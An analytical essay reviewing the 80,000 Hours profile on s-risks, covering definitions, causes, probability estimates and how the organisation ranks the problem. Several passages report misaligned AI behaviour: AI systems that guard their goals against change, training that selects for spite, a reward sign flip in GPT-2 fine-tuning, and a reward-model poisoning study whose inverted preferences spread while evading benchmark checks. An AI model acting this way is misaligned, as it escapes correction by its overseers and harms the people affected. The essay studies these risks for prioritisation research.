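# The 80,000 Hours problem profile on s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering)

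## What is the 80,000 Hours profile, and what does it mean by an s-risk?

S-risks, short for "suffering risks", are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. *‘S-risks’* is a short introduction to them for people deciding what to do with their careers; the AI-narrated version lasts nine minutes. Benjamin Hilton wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, which published it on its website on 16 September 2022. The page lists its "Profile depth" as "Exploratory", the organisation's label for a shallow look. In August 2022, Hilton had finished a profile on existential risks from AI, which 80,000 Hours announced as its "longest and most in-depth".

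The text seems to have hardly changed since. On 4 November 2026, the archive of s-risk material on the 80,000 Hours site still listed the profile under September 2022 and contained no successor. A copy of the page from October 2025 has the same summary, headings and number of footnotes as the narrated version. Somebody edited it at least once, because the reading list includes a podcast episode with the philosopher Jeff Sebo that came out in November 2023.

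80,000 Hours offers guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, and since April 2025 it has concentrated on careers that bear on advanced AI. A problem profile is its standard article on one world problem: why the problem might deserve more people, and what those people could do. In 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* the organisation asks readers to take its articles as the views of individual authors, with plenty of input from colleagues. Where a field has few experts, staff read what research there is, reason about the question themselves and try not to lean too hard on preliminary work. S-risks are a clear case of such a field. (Hilton came to it as a generalist, a research analyst who had worked for the UK Government and done some economics and physics.)

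80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how many individuals a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money are already devoted to it. Solvability is how much of the problem would go away if investment in it doubled. The three factors roughly multiply, so an extra worker has ten times the impact on a problem that is ten times larger but otherwise equal. Neglectedness matters because early workers take the easiest opportunities, which leaves diminishing returns for those who follow. 80,000 Hours thinks that if two problems are similar in scale but one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.

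Applying these tests to s-risks requires first defining the term, and the assessment of scale depends most on that definition.

### Two definitions in one profile

Hilton uses two definitions of an s-risk. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours profile, people in this field want to make it less likely that anything will ever cause "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far". Later, when discussing probability, Hilton notes that there are several definitions and that people often mean "outcomes so bad that they are worse than the extinction of humanity". An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *S-risks*, uses this stronger sense, describing a fate that affects more beings than would otherwise exist and makes their lives worse than non-existence.

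These diverge sharply when the future population is very large. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on s-risks from AI, describes an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by more than a million billion to one, so if their lives are anything like miserable human lives, their suffering far exceeds any in human history. But they make up only one in ten billion of their civilisation, which would be less than one person on a planet of eight billion.

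Whether this future is worse than extinction depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Most people would say it obviously isn't worse. If the misery and the happiness are equally intense, it is worse than an empty universe only for someone who requires more than ten billion happy lives to outweigh one miserable life. Some people do require that, or hold that no amount of happiness could ever be enough. So two people with identical forecasts can disagree about whether a given future is an s-risk in the second sense, because that definition depends on a moral judgement. The first definition needs only a total of suffering, but it covers futures most people would be delighted to get. Even that total involves some judgement, since the figure for Earth's history changes greatly depending on whether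 one counts fish and insects.

An outcome can also be worse than extinction without being an s-risk. A regime that tortured a million people for a few thousand years and then collapsed, leaving no survivors, would arguably be worse than immediate extinction, but it would add little to all the suffering Earth has already seen. Hilton's own example of an outcome worse than extinction is a totalitarian dictatorship in which people suffer indefinitely. Hilton adds that s-risk researchers often have something worse in mind, such as the same dictatorship with the technology to settle space.

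The difference between the two definitions matters because Hilton's guess that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction applies only to the second. It does not apply to the summary's definition, "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth".

The specialists Hilton draws on use other standards. Althaus and Gloor count an event as an s-risk if it would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and by "significant" they mean significant relative to the preventable suffering one expects in the future, not to past suffering. Suppose we already expected preventable suffering equal to a million times Earth's total so far. An event that added a hundred times Earth's total would easily pass Hilton's first test but fail theirs, because it would add only a ten-thousandth of what we already expected. The advantage of this definition is that any s-risk must matter to someone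 who wants to reduce suffering, provided there is some way to prevent it. An odd consequence is that the more suffering one expects, the worse an event has to be to qualify.

In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018), who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), defines s-risks as involving suffering that exceeds current suffering by several orders of magnitude. He concludes that animal agriculture is not an s-risk that has already happened. Its current scale is too small, though by 2020 it killed about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

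### How s-risks relate to existential risks

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* defines it similarly, as the permanent loss of civilisation's future potential through extinction or "lock-in of a worse future".

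S-risks only partly overlap with this category. Extinction that leaves no suffering minds behind is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, while a permanent tyranny across many star systems is both. Althaus and Gloor count the event with 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because the civilisation keeps practically all of its potential. Hilton notes in a footnote that extinction and an s-risk could happen together if an AI system wiped out humanity and kept developing technology, while animals or digital minds (computer-based minds that could have experiences) remained and suffered from its actions.

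Max Daniel classified s-risks differently in a 2017 talk that the profile links to, *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*. He called them a subclass of existential risk, distinct from the better-known extinction risks, and defined them as risks of severe involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale, exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Under that definition, the subclass claim looks wrong for futures like the one above, where the suffering is enormous but civilisation keeps its potential. The claim is much more plausible for permanent outcomes that are worse than extinction, because a civilisation stuck in one has plainly lost its potential.

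Hilton takes no side in this dispute and describes the difference as one of emphasis, since work on existential risk puts no special weight on avoiding extreme suffering and s-risk research tries to fill that gap. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), the philosopher Simon Knutsson says one reason to study existential risks and s-risks together is that measures against one risk may increase another. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which might help humanity survive a catastrophe but would also make a bad future more likely if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. They think efforts to make the world more stable plausibly reduce both kinds of risk.

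### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

Hilton sorts s-risks by how they come about, and credits CRS with the scheme, which is Baumann's.

Agential s-risks come from actors who cause harm intentionally. Hilton mentions powerful actors who want to do harm, or who feel hatred or indifference towards other ethnic groups, species or forms of sentient life. Hilton also includes "negative-sum strategic interactions", conflicts in which the parties lose more in total than they gain. Baumann gives more specific possible causes: sadism, tribal hatred, a desire for vengeance, or a war in which one side threatens to cause the worst outcome it can unless the other side yields.

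Incidental s-risks are side effects that arise when the efficient way to achieve some other goal involves suffering. Hilton's examples are economic production (factory farming today), the search for information (animal testing, or simulations of conscious beings) and violent entertainment (gladiator fights in the past). The worry is that suffering could arise in the same way with far more victims. Baumann suggests that machines might also suffer as a side effect of how they learn. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so negative reward signals may make learning more efficient, and sufficiently complex artificial learners might suffer from them.

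Natural s-risks involve no agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and Hilton notes that similar suffering could one day exist across the universe, or might already. Baumann finds this type the least worrying of the three, since we see no sign of life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

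Hilton classes indifference under agential s-risks, while Baumann classes it under incidental ones. Baumann's placement makes more sense. A company that keeps hens in cages does so because it doesn't care enough to pay for anything better, not because it wants them to suffer, and that is the standard case of an incidental harm. The remedies also differ. Keeping sadists out of power does nothing about indifference. A cheap alternative that involves no suffering could help a lot with indifference, but it wouldn't stop sadists.

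### How much of the profile is about AI

Little of the profile is about AI. Hilton names AI, surveillance technology, and new nuclear or biological weapons as things that may concentrate power in the hands of whoever develops and controls them. Hilton also mentions digital minds as possible victims, and says that humanity is almost completely insensitive to the welfare of animals today, let alone that of future digital consciousness. A footnote discusses an AI that outlives us, and the part on how to help has a short passage about AI systems that interact badly with one another or with people, and about design mistakes with extremely bad results. Hilton does not explain step by step how an AI system would cause an s-risk.

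Althaus and Gloor, who specialize in these risks, start from an AI that is powerful and morally indifferent. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources, and settling space brings the most resources, so such a system has a reason to expand whatever its goal. It might then build fleets of worker robots, or supercomputers that simulate early Earths for scientific purposes, and some of these could contain minds that suffer. If its goals included no concern for suffering, it would accept that suffering for even the slightest gain. Even if only a small fraction of its resources went to such uses, the total suffering would be enormous. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that the same process might create happy minds too. They describe a second route, extortion, in which a faction without compassion threatens to create suffering because it knows that its rival cares about it.

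In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni explains why this could be settled early. An AI with fixed aims judges every plan by its current aims, so DiGiovanni argues that it will tend to stop anyone from changing them and to make sure its successors share them. The first system able both to beat its rivals and to protect its goals in this way could put the world into a state that lasts for a very long time. If those goals permitted vast suffering, later generations might have no chance to correct the mistake.

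These arguments about what agents with certain goals would do contain several steps that nobody has been able to test. One is that digital minds can suffer, which DiGiovanni acknowledges is philosophically controversial. Baumann calls the scenarios in the typology "mostly informed guesses for illustrative purposes". He thinks they might together account for only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from developments as unforeseeable to us as the atomic bomb was to medieval scholars.

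## Why does the profile take s-risks seriously, and how likely are they?

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hilton argues for concern about s-risks without relying on any single scenario. The argument starts with the permanent dictatorship described earlier, which could arise if new technology concentrates power in a few hands. If humanity avoids extinction, technology will probably keep advancing and our descendants will probably settle space in some sense, so the dictatorship could grow to an astronomical size. Its victims might include animals and digital minds, since humanity already disregards most animal suffering. Better technology also lets people do more, so if somebody has a motive to create suffering on a huge scale, there is a reasonable chance that they will be able to. Hilton cites factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery as precedents.

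### Which steps rest on evidence

The precedents are the strongest part of the argument. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni points out that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and that the yearly number has since grown several times over. According to Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Human lives plausibly improved over the same decades. So a civilisation can become richer and more capable while causing far more suffering to beings who have no say in it.

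Hilton's remark that humanity is almost insensitive to animal welfare is too strong as a description of attitudes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that most people around the world express concern for farm animals, although indirect questioning suggests that they care much less than they say. The remark describes behaviour better, because meat consumption per head has grown for more than fifty years. Extending it to digital minds is conjecture, since people might sympathise more readily with a program that can talk than with a farm animal.

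History also supports the general point about technology. *Non-Negligible*, an undated article by the Center for Reducing Suffering, gives the example of twentieth-century war, in which trains, electricity, mechanised weapons and nuclear fission led to horrors that earlier generations could not have imagined. The permanent dictatorship and its expansion into space are conjecture, because no regime has made itself permanent and nobody has settled another planet.

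The precedents also don't fit the dictatorship very well. No agent causes most of the suffering of wild animals, and the suffering in factory farming is a by-product of producing cheap food. DiGiovanni similarly says that, corporal punishment aside, slaveholders generally did not aim to cause suffering, and that societies permitted slavery because they gave the victims too little moral consideration. So these are good precedents for incidental and natural s-risks, but weak ones for s-risks caused by agents who want others to suffer.

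DiGiovanni cites other evidence for the risk of deliberate cruelty. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, which suggests that people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and keen on power. Many people also feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A dictator with that intuition and the right technology could punish people on a vast scale without being a sadist.

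### Incentives and the pull towards happiness

Hilton gives two reasons why s-risks might be too improbable to focus on. There may be strong incentives to prevent them, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering, a "deep asymmetry" that might keep the risk low. Hilton qualifies this by saying it is unclear whether life has continually improved over history.

Both are good reasons to expect powerful agents to prevent disasters that would hurt them, but much weaker reasons to expect them not to exploit minds that cannot retaliate. A hen and a farmer both try to avoid pain, but the farmer chooses the size of the hen's cage. Intelligence doesn't solve this problem. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik points out that plenty of brilliant people eat meat while knowing what suffering it causes, and that superintelligences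 could be similarly indifferent to suffering they understand.

In a footnote, Hilton adds that the asymmetry might run the other way. Widespread, extreme suffering seems bad on many worldviews, while a flourishing future may need several things at once, such as justice, beauty and happiness. Hilton credits DiGiovanni with the idea that disvalue is less complex than value. Intense suffering may require only a mind in pain. But if, for example, a flourishing future needs five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

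This is a reason to think flourishing is hard to achieve, but it doesn't make astronomical suffering likely. The other two-thirds of those futures could be mediocre or empty, and even a simple outcome needs a cause. Simplicity makes suffering easier to create, whether deliberately or by accident. DiGiovanni also draws a hopeful conclusion from the same premise, which is that it may be easier to prevent one simple bad condition than to secure every part of a utopia. That is true only if people can recognise the bad condition in time.

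Biology gives the footnote some support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest several reasons why pain seems easier to produce on demand than pleasure. Animals escape from pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense to teach them as much. One bad injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single piece of good luck could increase it. Boredom also stops animals from enjoying the same pleasure indefinitely. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that these evolutionary pressures would not apply to designed digital minds. The asymmetry is therefore best supported for animals, and perhaps for simulations that copy them faithfully.

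### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether a future in which our descendants settle space would be good overall. They begin by projecting today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals into space, and get no clear answer. The result is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts as a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, and the suffering of wild animals outweighs human happiness. Changing other assumptions, in which they also have little confidence, could make the result positive or negative too.

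Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future agents will want. They compare those agents' preferences about the world beyond themselves with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. The two are parallel if future agents value what we would value, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would disvalue, and orthogonal if they care about things to which we are neutral. The space of possible preferences is vast, so agents whose values drift away from ours are much more likely to become indifferent to what we care about than to want the exact opposite. A standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips.

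Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to spend far more resources on creating happy minds than on creating miserable ones. They think these minds could matter more than side effects, because a mind designed for intense experience would produce much more of it per unit of resources than a mind designed to do a job. They see some support for their expectation in people today, most of whom would prefer others to be happy, all else equal. Societies also have rules against hurting people but none against helping them. Humans do cause a lot of suffering, but mostly because they are indifferent or "lazy". Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that this is hard to quantify.

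The argument works well against s-risks that would occur only if somebody wanted them, but it is much weaker against those that result from indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that side effects could be devastating and that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects. They answer that an indifferent agent's side effects are random on average, and that even a little concern for sentient "tools" could do much to reduce their suffering.

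The claim about randomness is doubtful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that broiler chickens may spend the last two weeks of their lives in pain because breeders have made them too heavy for their joints. Breeding for meat lowered welfare rather than changing it at random. Farms do provide some benefits, such as regular food and water, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz still judge the average life on a factory farm to be probably negative. For digital minds, much depends on whether suffering helps them do their work and how hard it would be to remove, and nobody knows either.

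Their conclusion is also about the average value of the future, which could be positive even if s-risks had a substantial probability, as long as the good futures were good enough. The comparison between indifferent and opposite preferences assumes that nothing systematically produces opposite preferences.

### Three routes through misaligned AI

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers intended. DiGiovanni describes three ways such an AI could cause an s-risk, apart from conflict between AI systems.

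An AI might use suffering minds as a means to something else, as with the worker robots and simulated Earths that Althaus and Gloor describe. DiGiovanni thinks suffering workers are unlikely by default if it is very easy to design workers that don't suffer. If it is difficult, some agents won't make the effort. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life to predict how alien civilisations behave. Relieving the simulated animals' suffering would make the simulation less accurate, so the AI would have a reason not to do it.

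Training might also select for spite. Evolution produced malevolent and vengeful traits in humans, and DiGiovanni argues that AI training could favour a preference for harming others in a similar way. In a contest, for example, a system might be able to give up one point to make its rival lose three, which lowers its own score but gains it two points on the rival. If developers keep whichever system finishes ahead, they will unintentionally select for a willingness to do harm. Vengefulness can also help a system, because rivals learn to leave a vengeful opponent alone. An AI could also pick it up by imitating people, and DiGiovanni mentions Bing's chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. But a chatbot's outbursts are weak evidence that an AI would hold a lasting goal of this kind.

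The last route is the near miss, in which an AI learns human values almost correctly, but with an error that leads it to produce suffering. Most possible goals ignore suffering, so most alignment failures would leave an AI indifferent to it. But an AI that had nearly learned our values would take suffering into account, and if it was meant to score outcomes as happiness minus suffering, one wrong sign would make the score happiness plus suffering. Near misses could therefore make anti-parallel preferences much more common than their share of all possible preferences suggests. DiGiovanni accepts that, as a result, some progress on alignment could increase the danger.

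OpenAI had a low-stakes case in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes training a language model on human judgements, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) identifies the model as the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People chose the best of several text samples, and a second system, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from natural language.

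While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent English that would get bad ratings. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the process, could have prevented the problem.

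The reward contained detailed information about what people disliked, so reversing it trained the model to produce that. This is only slight evidence about s-risks, because the harm was confined to text. A dangerous near miss would also have to go undetected in testing, and anyone watching would have noticed this error immediately.

A more recent experiment suggests that some inversions could. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two advanced reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. Before this training, the reward model built on Meta's Llama preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 test pairs. In seven fields outside its training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs on average after the medical training and 97% after the financial training.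 Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points. When the researchers instead trained it to prefer polite medical advice, it chose the harmful answer in fewer than 10% of test pairs.

The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Across eight of these questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, and the harm was mostly bad advice. Their result makes it more plausible that an inverted preference could spread and escape notice, but it doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

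### Estimates of the probability

Hilton guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, with a probability "much lower than risks of human extinction", but gives no number or calculation. Hilton adds that it is hard to know because so few people study the question. DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than suffering.

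In his 2017 talk, Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by superintelligent AI. He said that anyone who already worries about a paperclip maximiser needs only a few more assumptions to worry about s-risks, for example that it would run simulations containing minds that suffer. But each assumption lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, a 50% chance that the AI would create astronomical numbers of them, and a 50% chance that their lives would be bad. This route to an s-risk would then be one-eighth as likely as the AI takeover it starts from. Other routes would add to the total probability of an s-risk.

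Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. A future with a miserable minority and a much larger happy majority could count as an s-risk under Daniel's definition, but not under the stricter one behind Hilton's guess.

Nobody appears to have published a numerical estimate for s-risks with a clear definition and a defensible method. Figures that appear in online discussions are guesses. Estimates for better-known dangers are not very reliable either. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review of 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, found no single best method for producing such estimates.

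The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that no one can calculate a precise probability of an s-risk, but argues that the probability is too high to neglect because there are many independent routes to one. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, industrial animal farming could still expand. Twenty independent routes with a chance of one in a thousand each would give a combined chance of about 2%. But many of the routes share a requirement, such as the settlement of space, and their combined probability cannot be higher than the probability of that requirement. The size of the individual chances matters even more, because twenty routes at one in a billion each would give a combined chance of only one in fifty million. The argument therefore works only if at least one route is reasonably likely by itself. The best candidate is suffering as a by-product of production,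 because this kind of suffering has already grown quickly through factory farming.

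## How high does 80,000 Hours rank s-risks, and is the ranking justified?

80,000 Hours has said since 2020 that s-risks might turn out to be among the most pressing problems, but it has never ranked them at the top. It has changed its wording several times and has also changed how it defines the problem.

### The ranking since 2020

In 2020, 80,000 Hours posted lists on the Effective Altruism Forum of issues that the effective altruism community had mostly not worked on. Staff combined suggestions from six advisers with their own research, and leaned towards including anything that came up twice. They listed s-risks as one of 17 "Potential highest priorities", alongside great power conflict, voting reform and atomic-scale manufacturing. Staff thought these issues might be as pressing as the organisation's priority problems, but hadn't investigated them enough to know. In a two-sentence entry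 with a link, 80,000 Hours defined an s-risk as a risk of an outcome much worse than extinction, and treated research on s-risks as a branch of global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most.

The rating was the same in 2022. The EA Forum's *S-risk* topic page, citing that year's list, describes a "potential highest priority area" as an issue that could rank as a top global challenge if someone examined it more thoroughly.

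That September, 80,000 Hours labelled Hilton's profile "Sometimes recommended". It said that work on s-risks could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities than on its top problems. The label gives only a vague idea of how far s-risks rank below the top problems. In 2016, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours gave the same label to every area outside its top three. These included health in developing countries, which it rated over a thousand times less promising than risks from AI.

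In March 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* listed six causes "in no particular order", with s-risks last. 80,000 Hours warned that these areas might be full of dead ends, but said that one of them could still be the best option for a self-directed person who found a way to contribute. It used the broader definition of s-risks from the summary of Hilton's profile, and said that suffering on this scale didn't seem too remote to take seriously. The 2020 entry had assessed a narrower category, limited to outcomes much worse than extinction.

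The ranking next changed in June 2025, after 80,000 Hours had turned towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* kept s-risks among the "emerging priorities", more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. Two issues listed alongside s-risks in 2020 had moved up. Great power conflict now had its own place in the main ranking, and 80,000 Hours had replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with a profile on AI-enabled power grabs, which it ranked near the top. Hilton's case for s-risks starts from a permanent dictatorship, so part of it now falls under that higher-ranked problem.

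The latest evidence from 2026 is that 80,000 Hours still treats s-risks as an emerging priority, though earlier sources from that year leave their placement a little unclear. A January copy of the ranking in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) has "Emerging Challenges" fourth of nine, behind power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. On 3 March, the 80,000 Hours list had short descriptions of five emerging issues, none of them about s-risks. Its June career guide also gives examples of emerging issues without mentioning s-risks. But on 4 November, the menu of the 80,000 Hours website listed s-risks with five other issues under "Emerging priorities", separate from the seven "Core problems".

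In its career guide, 80,000 Hours says the right person could have even more impact by pioneering an emerging issue than by working on one of its top three problems, so calling an issue emerging doesn't simply rank it lower.

### A worked comparison with extinction

Hilton gives two reasons for focusing on extinction rather than s-risks: s-risks, in the sense of outcomes worse than extinction, are much less likely, and there are fewer good opportunities to work on them. A calculation with invented probabilities helps show how much each reason matters.

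Suppose extinction has a 10% chance of happening and an s-risk has a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that the two are equally solvable and already receive equal resources. The s-risk would then have to be 100 times as bad as extinction to matter as much, because it is 100 times less likely.

Far fewer people work on s-risks than on risks from AI. In the 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. In March 2026, it estimated that fewer than 10,000 people were working to reduce risks from AI. In its June 2026 career guide, it gave a narrower figure of about 1,000 people doing research on AI alignment and control, based on a 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety researchers.

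The table gives how many times as bad as extinction the s-risk would have to be for an extra person to do equal good on either problem. If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem, someone joining an s-risk field of 50 removes 200 times as large a share of the problem as someone joining an extinction-risk field of 10,000. This lowers the required badness from 100 to 0.5. If the extinction-risk field has 1,000 people, the advantage is twentyfold and the required badness is 5. Lower solvability for the s-risk raises these numbers.

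| People already working on extinction risk | S-risks equally solvable | S-risks a tenth as solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 |

Under the stricter definition, an s-risk is worse than extinction, so it always passes a threshold of 0.5 times as bad as extinction. If solvability is divided by ten, the threshold rises to 5 times as bad, and a future only twice as bad as extinction no longer passes.

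Pessimism about how well the future will go without a catastrophe raises the priority of s-risks relative to extinction, even for people who count happiness and suffering equally. Suppose a vast happy future has a value of 1, an empty one 0 and an equally vast miserable one −1. If we would otherwise expect the happy future, extinction would be a loss of 1 and the s-risk a loss of 2, so the s-risk is twice as bad. If we would otherwise expect a future worth only 0.1, the losses would be 0.1 and 1.1, so the s-risk is 11 times as bad.

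The headcounts are the weakest part of this calculation. The s-risk figure is an upper limit from 2022, while the other two are for 2025 and 2026. If 200 people now work on s-risks, the thresholds in the middle column become 2 and 20. People with other aims may also reduce s-risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation, which many people try to reduce because they want better government. If such work counts, s-risks are less neglected than they look.

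At least one problem ranked above s-risks is also neglected. 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people focus directly on stopping the use of AI to concentrate power, and it ranks that problem second. The case for ranking it above s-risks must therefore rest on its probability, its scale or the available work. The assumption that each newcomer contributes less than the last is also doubtful in fields this small. Early researchers sometimes find the easiest opportunities, but may also spend years working out which questions are worth asking.

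S-risks could be more or less solvable than other problems. DiGiovanni argues that preventing the worst outcomes from AI may require controlling only certain features of its behaviour, which could be easier than making it fully share human intentions. Stopping malevolent people may also be easier than influencing an AI, because their behaviour is easier to predict. But DiGiovanni adds that these smaller problems deserve priority only if others wouldn't solve them anyway.

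A low probability would not be enough to justify the ranking, because neglectedness can offset a 100-fold gap in probability. The shortage of good openings is a better reason, and it makes "emerging priority" a sensible ranking for s-risks. But that reason applies to the average reader. 80,000 Hours says that a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them better, which is a bigger difference than any threshold in the table. Someone with an unusually good opening in s-risk research should therefore give that opening more weight than the ranking.

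### Reasons to rank s-risks lower

The main objections concern s-risks or efforts to shape the distant future, rather than Hilton's profile in particular. One is that the true probability may be far below 0.1%. At one in a billion, an s-risk would have to be 500,000 times as bad as extinction, even after the adjustment for 50 people against 10,000. Anyone can keep s-risks on top by imagining a still larger catastrophe, so it is reasonable to distrust the argument.

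DiGiovanni accepts that the case fails if the worst outcomes are too unlikely to matter in practice, but cites specific mechanisms and historical precedents in reply. 80,000 Hours is also unusually willing to back long shots, because it cares about expected value, the average result weighted by probability. It acknowledges that others prefer problems where they can be more confident of making a difference.

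Work on extinction has a similar difficulty. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. Because the future could be so large, the donation still adds about 9,000 expected years of human life, compared with 630 for a donation to buy malaria nets. Anyone who ignores tiny chances of making a difference would have to reject this donation too. Still, the objection is stronger against s-risks. If extinction has a 10% chance of happening, everyone working on it together has a fair chance of preventing something that would otherwise have happened. If s-risks have a 0.1% chance, even a movement that eliminated them completely would have a 99.9% chance of having prevented nothing.

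A different worry, cluelessness, is that we cannot tell whether an action makes the far future better or worse. For example, helping humanity settle space might allow our descendants to relieve animal suffering on other planets, but it would also give them the resources to cause far more suffering. Small improvements made today could fade out or turn harmful for reasons nobody can foresee.

DiGiovanni offers two replies. The first is that the world may soon enter one of two very long-lasting states, one of which is more prone to s-risks. We would then need to predict only what makes the safer state more likely, not everything that happens over the next million years. The second is that we could put later generations, who will know more, in a better position to act. Either way, we would not have to predict as far ahead, but we would still have to know which state is safer or what will help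 those generations, and DiGiovanni admits that identifying the safer state may be very hard. Cluelessness also affects work on extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* lists uncertainties that could make even preventing extinction harmful on average. The objection is therefore strongest against particular projects, and it helps to explain why 80,000 Hours knows of so few good ones.

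Humanity might also correct its course if it survives. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has argued that people who are unsure about ethics should preserve "option value" by preventing extinction, which is irreversible. Our descendants could then think carefully about morality and might discover priorities we have missed.

DiGiovanni counters that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which people with ordinary human values have lost control. An AI might have permanently disempowered humanity, or people might have settled distant stars before they had finished reflecting, leaving their civilisations too far apart to coordinate. I find this convincing for permanent s-risks, because survival has little option value if the survivors cannot change course. There is also a danger of double counting. If our descendants would probably stop an s-risk in time, the low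 probability we give it should already reflect that.

### Reasons to rank them higher

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give more weight to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, than to creating happiness. DiGiovanni distinguishes several versions. On some, enough happiness can compensate for suffering, while on others, preventing the worst suffering has absolute priority, so no gain in happiness could justify a net increase in such suffering. According to a related view, the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

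These views make s-risks much more important relative to extinction. Under the Asymmetry, extinction harms the eight billion people who die, but the absence of happy future generations is no loss. An s-risk with eight trillion victims, each harmed as badly as a person who is killed, would then be a thousand times as bad as extinction, well above every threshold in the table. If preventing extreme suffering has absolute priority, even a tiny reduction in the risk matters more than any amount of lost happiness.

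A less radical view has a similar effect. Many people think that extra happy lives add less and less value as a population grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the one before. Suppose that one happy planet balances one miserable planet, but the value of happy planets grows only with the square root of their number. Ten thousand happy planets would then balance only 100 miserable ones.

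Classical utilitarians reject these asymmetries and count the loss of happy lives in full. 80,000 Hours also gives great weight to the future that extinction would destroy. Its ranking is not a mistake given those values, but a reader with a suffering-focused view has good reason to rank s-risks much higher.

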